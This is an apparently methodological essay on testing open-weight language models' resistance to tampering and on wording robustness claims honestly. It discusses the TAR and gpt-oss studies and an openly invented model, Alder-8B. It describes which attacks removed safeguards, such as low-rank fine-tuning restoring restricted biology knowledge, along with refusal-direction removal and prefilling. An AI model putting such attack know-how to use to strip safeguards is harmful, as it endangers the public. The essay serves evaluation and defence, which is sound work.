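All four attacks in TamperTest use full fine-tuning with the same learning rate but different data. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the models' ranking stayed largely the same across them. The ranking therefore didn't depend much on the training text, but it could still change under different settings, and especially under a different family of attack.

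### Attacks the defence has never met

Developers have to test a defence repeatedly while they build it. If a developer tries 30 versions of a worthless defence, and each has a 5% chance of surviving the test attack by luck, the chance that at least one survives is 79%.

Developers can divide attacks the way machine-learning researchers divide data, into a development set that they use as often as they like and a test set that they use only after the defence is finished. Each family of attacks should go entirely into one set. If a developer works with some fine-tuning datasets and tests with others, the defence may pass because it interferes with fine-tuning in general, and the result is little evidence of resistance to pruning or direction removal.

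Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks use fine-tuning, so a defence built against fine-tuning mostly faces the kind of attack its developers expected. A public benchmark also stops being a held-out test once developers tune their defences on it. Hossain and colleagues include a tool for this. It is useful for building better defences, but an evaluator then needs other attacks for the final test. Some of these can stay secret until the defence is finished, as the UK institute's attack did in Che and colleagues' study.

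### Attacks designed for the defence

Searching over settings can tune an attack to a model, but it can't find an attack that those settings don't cover. To build an adaptive attack, the tester identifies an assumption the defence relies on and designs an attack that violates it, as Qi and colleagues did with their schedule for TAR.

Much of the case for adaptive testing comes from research on image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that many published defences only made gradients hard for an attacker to use, and broke them with attacks that worked around this. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on such failures to write advice for evaluators. By 2020 many authors were including adaptive attacks in their papers, but Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks were often too weak and better ones broke the defences. Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025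 for defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and malicious instructions.

A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the testers are more skilled. One way to check their skill is to give them a second model whose defence has a known weakness, without telling them about the weakness. If they miss it, their failure to break the first model means little. The report should also describe the adaptive attacks that failed and the time spent on them, because "we tried adaptive attacks" could mean an afternoon of work or three months.

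### Testers with nothing to lose

People who have spent a year on a defence have an incentive to be satisfied when their own attacks on it fail. In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues note that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other people test them.

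The two figures are in different units, though they are often read as showing a gap of tenfold or more. A training step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make 625 steps, which is also several hundred. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. For TAR, at least, the gap is real, because the 5,000 steps first claimed and the 500 or so that held up are in the same unit.

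Outside testers also make mistakes, which tend to make a defence look weaker than it is. TamperBench tested TAR and the other four published defences on the models their developers released, which avoids the risk of rebuilding a defence badly. Hossain and colleagues did rebuild seven defences for their toolkit. SDD had little effect until they raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did the original code when they ran it. Without these checks, they could have blamed SDD's weak result on the method instead of the learning rate, or RSN-Tune's failure on their own rebuild. An outside tester should therefore reproduce the developer's result before trying to overturn it.

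Testers can also be more or less independent. Two TamperBench authors helped to develop Triplet, which the earlier version of the study named the leading defence. In the final version, which used stronger attacks and a second automatic judge, average harmfulness was 0.70 with Triplet and 0.76 with no defence. There is no sign that the two favoured their own method, and every defence faced the same attacks. Still, a developer who wants an independent result should choose testers with no defence in the comparison and let them publish whatever they find.

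### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

These precautions all test whether a model keeps its safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) study what happens if it loses them. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, the researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They do not claim that gpt-oss resists tampering. Further training brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its abilities.

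Wallace and colleagues imagine a much stronger attacker than most. This attacker has the skills to run advanced training, can collect specialised data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to use a web browser for biology questions and to solve hacking exercises in a terminal, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas.

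The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On a set of outside tests, the two models averaged about the same. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model never did better than o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

A worst-case study can support a release without any evidence of tamper resistance, because it provides evidence about the loss in the earlier calculation of whether release is worthwhile. Tests of resistance provide evidence about R, which hardly affects the result if the loss is small enough.

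A test can also give a false pass by failing to bring out everything the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents they had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, which makes those models look less dangerous than they could be and exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to the existing risk. But they warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because small increases in risk from successive releases could add up to a large one.

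When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### When to stop

To refute a claim, testers can stop once an attack within the threat model has succeeded and somebody has repeated it. Stopping after a run of failed attacks is harder to justify, and the developer should set the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise it's tempting to stop while the results look good.

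The attacker's budget gives a minimum. Suppose that the evaluator makes n trials and the attacker later makes m, all drawn at random from the same set of configurations. Each trial is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the chance that the attacker finds something better than the evaluator did is

> m / (n + m)

If the evaluator and the attacker run the same number of trials, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a stronger attack than the evaluator did. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 times as many trials as the attacker runs. Alder-8B's threat model allows the attacker 20 fine-tuning runs, so the evaluator would need 380. A guided search may need fewer, and the attacker's improvement may be too small to matter. But if the evaluator runs fewer trials than the attacker is allowed, they haven't tested the claim.

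Above that minimum, evaluators should check whether more effort still changes the result. Wallace and colleagues tried several further ways to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance, and none added more than four percentage points, which is a reasonable point to stop. But a plateau can be misleading if evaluators expand the wrong part of the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues gave one fine-tuning attack a wider choice of training algorithms, and it got no stronger in 70 trials. When they gave it 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, its best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Before stopping, evaluators should vary each part of the budget separately, including the data.

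A plateau within one family of attacks doesn't show how a model would fare against families that nobody tried. TamperBench's nine attacks don't include pruning, removing a refusal direction or prefilling. Its defended models all start from the same Llama model, and it tests refusals but not missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues list other ways of changing a model that researchers have not yet tried as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models, including merging it with another model, storing its weights at lower precision (quantization), and training a new model on its outputs. They also point out that nobody has compared how well models with and without dangerous knowledge can use web search on complex real-world tasks. For a model like Alder-8B, that comparison may matter more than another hundred fine-tuning runs.

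## How should a claim be worded so that readers do not overread it?

Most people who hear about a robustness test read only the title, the abstract or somebody else's summary, so they can come away with a false belief even if the test was sound and the authors reported every result. The reporting of TAR shows how this happens. Tamirisa and colleagues released a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so we can compare their wording before and after they corrected their experiments.

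### Two abstracts for one method

In the preprint's abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the 2025 abstract, after correcting the fault in their random seeds.

| | 2024 preprint | 2025 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
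| Conclusion in the abstract | Tamper resistance is a tractable problem | Progress on tamper resistance is possible |
| Attacker's budget in the threat model | For example, 1,000 to 5,000 steps | For example, 500 steps |
| Jailbreak prompts in the threat model | Not mentioned | Explicitly excluded |
| Attacks on the biology safeguard | 26 of 1,000 steps and 2 of 5,000 | 26 of 500 steps |
| Mean accuracy on restricted biology after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
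| Low-rank fine-tuning, in the main text | TAR is "not robust" to it | TAR shows "varying robustness" to it |

Even the preprint offered little support for "thousands" of steps. Almost all the attacks ran for exactly 1,000 steps, including every attack on the chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards. Only two ran for 5,000, and they differed only in learning rate.

The revised abstract corrects the number of steps but keeps the word "cannot". In the 2025 results, 500 steps of low-rank fine-tuning raised the protected model's accuracy on restricted biology to 68%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Read literally, the abstract is therefore still wrong by the paper's own figures. Tamirisa and colleagues report the exception in the main text, but people who read only the abstract won't see it.

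The description of this weakness also changed, from "not robust" in the preprint to "varying robustness". The new wording is fair if we take all three subjects together, because low-rank fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 38% in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity, compared with 48% and 46% for the undefended model. But for a reader who cares about biology, "not robust" was more informative.

Both abstracts also claim that TAR preserves the model's harmless capabilities, although the biology safeguard lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 67% to 55%, a loss of about 30% of the model's margin above chance. In the preprint's main text, Tamirisa and colleagues called the loss a "modest trade-off". In the conference paper's main text, they were more exact, giving an average loss of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects, but they kept the word "preserving" in the abstract.

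Even readers of the main text can miss relevant results. For the version of TAR that protects refusals, the main table shows that jailbreak attempts succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. The rates before tampering, 31.4% with TAR and 14.7% without it, appear only in an appendix table. TAR therefore made jailbreaks somewhat less likely to succeed after tampering but about twice as likely to succeed before it. Tamirisa and colleagues say that the rate before tampering was not their priority and suggest combining TAR with a stronger safeguard.

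### A mean that matches none of the attacks

A mean accuracy of 35.2% suggests that an attacker typically gets a model that answers about 35% of the biology questions correctly. None of the 26 attacks had that result. Eighteen left accuracy between 24% and 30%, and eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. Those eight were two low-rank attacks, two with a very low learning rate, two with a schedule that repeatedly restarts the learning rate, and two with an unusual training algorithm.

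Qi and colleagues criticised the mean in the preprint because low-rank fine-tuning, the most effective attack, made up only two of the 28 entries. They recommend allowing for clusters of similar attacks when averaging. But the result then depends on how we define the clusters, as these calculations from the 2025 figures show:

| Summary of the same 26 attacks | Accuracy on restricted biology |
|---|---|
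| Mean, with equal weight for each of the four data arrangements | 29% |
| Mean, with equal weight for each attack | 35% |
| Mean, with equal weight for full and low-rank fine-tuning | 49% |
| Worst attack | 68% |

Grouping the attacks by data makes TAR look better than the published mean, and grouping them by method makes it look much worse. The worst case doesn't depend on the grouping, and Qi and colleagues consider it the more important figure for security. Even 68% is an average over three seeds, so an attacker who kept the best run might do better.

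A claim should report how many attacks failed as well as the worst result, for example, "Eighteen of 26 attacks left accuracy at about 30% or below, and the worst raised it to 68%." This is more precise than the statement in both versions that accuracy stayed near chance for "nearly all" attacks, since 18 of 26 is 69%.

### What counts as one attack?

Tamirisa and colleagues call each of their 28 attack configurations an "adversary". Readers outside machine learning could easily imagine 28 people, each with their own way of breaking the model. All 28 were fine-tuning runs, and 20 of them used the same biology dataset with different settings. The conference paper dropped the two longest attacks and kept the other 26, including those 20.

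Two of the 26 attacks were also weak. They used a simple training algorithm and had no effect on LLMU, an older unlearning method, while each of the other 24 raised LLMU's accuracy to at least 55%. TAR's success against those two attacks is therefore little evidence of how it compares with LLMU.

Testing many settings was still worthwhile. If Tamirisa and colleagues had tried only full fine-tuning with their standard settings, they would have reported an accuracy of 25% and missed all eight of the more successful attacks. The number of configurations shows how thoroughly someone searched within a family of attacks, so the report should say that the tests covered one family, two methods, four data arrangements and 26 configurations.

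### Words that claim a mechanism

"The model has unlearned dangerous biology" is a claim about why the model does badly on a test, but the score alone doesn't establish the reason. A model may score no better than chance because it lacks the knowledge or because it can no longer match its answer to the right letter. Qi and colleagues advise caution with words such as "unlearning" and "forgetting", because training on unrelated text restored much of the supposedly lost knowledge.

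In privacy research, "unlearning" means removing the influence of a particular training example, such as one person's medical images. A data-protection lawyer might therefore read "unlearned" as a claim that the developer has deleted data.

Tamirisa and colleagues mostly call their goal "weaponization knowledge restriction", which is more careful than "unlearning" because a developer can restrict knowledge without removing it. But they also describe the result as an unlearning safeguard. The wording "scores 28% on restricted biology questions, where guessing gives 25%" doesn't imply that the knowledge was removed, and it remains true whatever later research finds about the cause of the low score.

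The choice of verb also affects how strong a claim sounds. According to a figure caption in the preprint, TAR "remains robust" to attacks much longer than the 64 steps used in training. The conference paper changed this to "can be robust". "Remains robust" implies that such attacks generally fail, while a single failed attack is enough to justify "can be robust". The new caption is therefore accurate but not very informative, and a count of failed and successful attacks would have been better than either wording.

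### What broad wording does to readers

The best evidence that wording changes what experts believe comes from medicine, where "spin" means presenting a treatment as more beneficial than the results justify. Boutron and colleagues (2014) measured its effect in the SPIIN trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*. They took abstracts with spin in their conclusions from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote them without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read an original or a rewritten abstract and rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

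Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the benefit 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points lower for rigor and were more interested in reading the full article. Their doubts about the trial's rigor therefore didn't cancel the effect of the wording. The effect is modest, though, and the interval only just excludes zero.

In *Generic language in scientific communication*, DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) found at least one generic statement in 89% of 1,149 psychology articles. A generic statement, such as "sleep improves memory" or "TAR resists fine-tuning", leaves out who or what was studied and how often the finding held. Generics were more common in the short lists of highlights than in abstracts. In three further studies with 1,578 participants in total, readers judged findings in generic form to be more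 important and more generalisable than similar findings stated with qualifications.

Many people now read papers through a language model's summary. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when told to be accurate, most of the models generalised more broadly than the original texts did, and the worst three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

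Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which readers can easily misunderstand. If people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, that ratio would mean the models did so in about 55% of theirs, or 2.7 times as many. The models they tested are now out of date, and current ones may do better or worse.

None of these studies involved papers on AI safety. The SPIIN trial is the most rigorous, but it concerned treatments whose main result was not significant, whereas TAR clearly outperformed the other defences on average. Readers who misread TAR's abstract will probably misjudge the scope of its claim, which is closer to what the other two studies examined. We can reasonably expect broad wording to mislead some readers of robustness claims, but we can't say how many or by how much. Policy staff may know less about the subject than the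 clinicians did about cancer, or they may be more suspicious of a developer's claims about its own model.

### A template for the claim

The claim should describe what the tests found, which may cover less than the threat model. This template puts the parts that readers need most into a few sentences:

> In [month and year], [tester] attacked [model and version] with [attack families] within [budget]. The worst result was [score and uncertainty] on [measure], compared with [score] for the undefended model. The safeguard reduces [capability] by [amount]. It fails against [attacks known to defeat it]. Nobody has tested it against [untested families].

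Known failures and untested attack families need separate sentences because a reader can plan around a known failure, but an untested family might be harmless or might break the safeguard completely. Naming the tester shows whether the people who built the defence also tested it. Readers can use the test date to work out which attacks didn't exist yet and so could not have been included.

With the results from the conference paper, the claim for TAR would be:

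> In results published in 2025, TAR's developers attacked their biology-restricted version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 configurations of full and low-rank fine-tuning, each lasting 500 steps. The most damaging one raised accuracy on restricted biology questions from 28% to 68% (the average of three runs), compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The safeguard lowers the model's score on a general exam from 67% to 55%. It fails against low-rank fine-tuning and some other changes to the fine-tuning settings. The developers did not test direct weight edits or jailbreak prompts after tampering.

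An abstract needs something shorter, but lack of space isn't a good reason to leave out the worst case. The sentence in the 2025 abstract that contains "cannot" has 27 words. This one has 23:

> After 500 steps, 18 of 26 fine-tuning attacks left TAR's biology accuracy near chance, but low-rank fine-tuning restored almost all the lost accuracy.

### One claim rewritten

Suppose the developer of Alder-8B, the invented model trained without dangerous biology text, had time to test it only against fine-tuning and prompts. The threat model also covered direct weight edits, activation changes and combined attacks. All the results below are invented.

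| Place | Overbroad claim | Scoped claim |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Alder-8B: A Tamper-Resistant Open-Weight Model | How Much Dangerous Biology Can Fine-Tuning Teach Alder-8B? |
| Abstract | Alder-8B has unlearned dangerous biology, and attackers cannot restore it even after thousands of steps of training. | In 380 fine-tuning runs of up to 10,000 steps, Alder-8B never got more than 36% of dangerous biology questions right, compared with 66% for an unfiltered model, but we have not tested direct weight edits or activation changes. |

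The new title claims less, so a developer might worry that fewer people will read the paper. If the title has to state a result, "Alder-8B Stays Below 40% on Dangerous Biology After 10,000 Steps of Fine-Tuning" would also be accurate, because it specifies the attack and its length.

A model card is a document that developers publish with a model to describe its uses and limits. It has room for every part of the template. The overbroad entry might be "Safety: tamper-resistant", which could become:

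| Field | Entry for Alder-8B |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, full-precision weights |
| Attacks and budget | 380 full and low-rank fine-tuning runs on public text, including biology papers, with at most 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens each; automated prompt searches and prefilling on the released model |
| Worst result | 36% on 1,000 unpublished questions (95% interval 33% to 39%), after low-rank fine-tuning; guessing gives 25% |
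| Comparison | 66% for the unfiltered model after the same search |
| Threshold | 40%, the score of an older model that experts consider harmless |
| Capability cost | At most two percentage points in general biology and writing |
| Known failure | 58% when the prompt contains a passage with the answer |
| In the threat model but untested | Direct weight edits, activation changes and combined attacks |
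| No claim | Harmful requests outside biology |
| Tester and date | The developer, September 2026; an outside laboratory repeated the five strongest attacks |

The interval of 33% to 39% shows how far the score might move with a different set of 1,000 questions, but readers could easily mistake it for a limit on what a different attack could achieve. An attacker who makes 20 runs similar to the developer's 380 has about a 5% chance of beating the developer's best result. The developer can't calculate a similar figure for attack families that nobody has tested.

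### Can a claim be too careful?

A developer can list every limitation and still mislead readers by putting the limitations in the wrong place. In an appendix to both versions, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that tamper resistance "can eventually be circumvented". The warning is fair, but someone who has read in the abstract that attackers "cannot remove" the safeguards has no reason to look for it. The most important limit should be in the same sentence as the result. Summaries may also be more likely to keep numbers such as "18 of 26" than a general warning at the end, although none of the studies above tested this.

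A claim can also be too narrow to be useful. "Alder-8B withstood run 212 with seed 7" is true, but a hospital or a government needs to know about attacks that haven't happened yet. The developer can add a prediction, labelled as such. For example, the model card could state that other prompt attacks will probably fail too, unless the prompt supplies the missing facts, because the model saw no dangerous biology text in training. Readers can then judge the reason separately from the results.

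Critics can make the opposite mistake and understate what a system does. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) argues that language researchers often do this in response to hype, for example by citing the failures of old models as if newer ones shared them. He thinks this damages the field's credibility and leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

Bowman warns about understating capabilities, but people can understate safeguards too. For example, "TAR doesn't work" would be an underclaim. In the 2025 biology tests, the four other defences ended with mean accuracies of 61% to 66%, compared with TAR's 35%, and TAR stayed near chance when the attacker used a dataset not used in its training. Qi and colleagues, whose attacks did the most to damage TAR's reputation, accept that it may still make attacks harder in some cases.

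Researchers should describe the evidence for a safeguard accurately, even if underclaiming is arguably the safer mistake. A developer who trusts a weak safeguard can't recall the weights after release, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence beforehand. But if researchers report every partial defence as worthless, developers can't tell which ones are worth combining or improving, and firms may ignore a safeguard that would have protected them from accidents.

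Claims that a safeguard has failed need the same details as claims that it works. A report of a break should name the version, the attack, the number of attempts and how capable the model was afterwards. Low-rank fine-tuning defeated TAR's biology safeguard on one Llama model, which is strong evidence about that safeguard but much weaker evidence about a method published two years later.

### What can a policymaker or deployer conclude?

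Claims about tamper resistance may eventually matter in court. Tamirisa and colleagues note that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a model that is easy to modify for critical harm could expose them to liability. Qi and colleagues note that recent policy work has suggested durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open-weight models. A rule that only required models to be "tamper-resistant" would be easy to satisfy, because developers could choose which attacks to test. A regulator could instead require developers to complete every field of the model card and explain why they left out any attack.

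A policymaker may conclude from Alder-8B's card that fine-tuning within the stated budget probably won't bring the model to the 40% threshold. The card doesn't show that people who download the model can't get dangerous knowledge from it, because they can also edit the model directly or change its activations, and nobody has tested either attack. If those attacks take little money or skill, a cautious policymaker should assume that someone will try them, and should ask for the tests before release.

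Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology-protected TAR model on economics text. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on restricted biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. A bank that wants to adapt the model could take this as some evidence that training on financial documents would work and leave the safeguard largely in place. But this was only one experiment with a low learning rate, so the bank should repeat the biology test on its own version.

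A biotechnology firm should be more careful, because Tamirisa and colleagues warn in an appendix that the model may perform poorly if a user fine-tunes it on data that contain some of the restricted material. That warning may matter more to the firm than the number of attacks TAR survived, so it belongs in the model card.

The tests covered only the released weights, so neither company can assume that the claim still holds after it fine-tunes the model, stores the weights at lower precision or merges them with another model. Each company can use the developer's card to see which tests to repeat, but the results on the card are for version 1.0.
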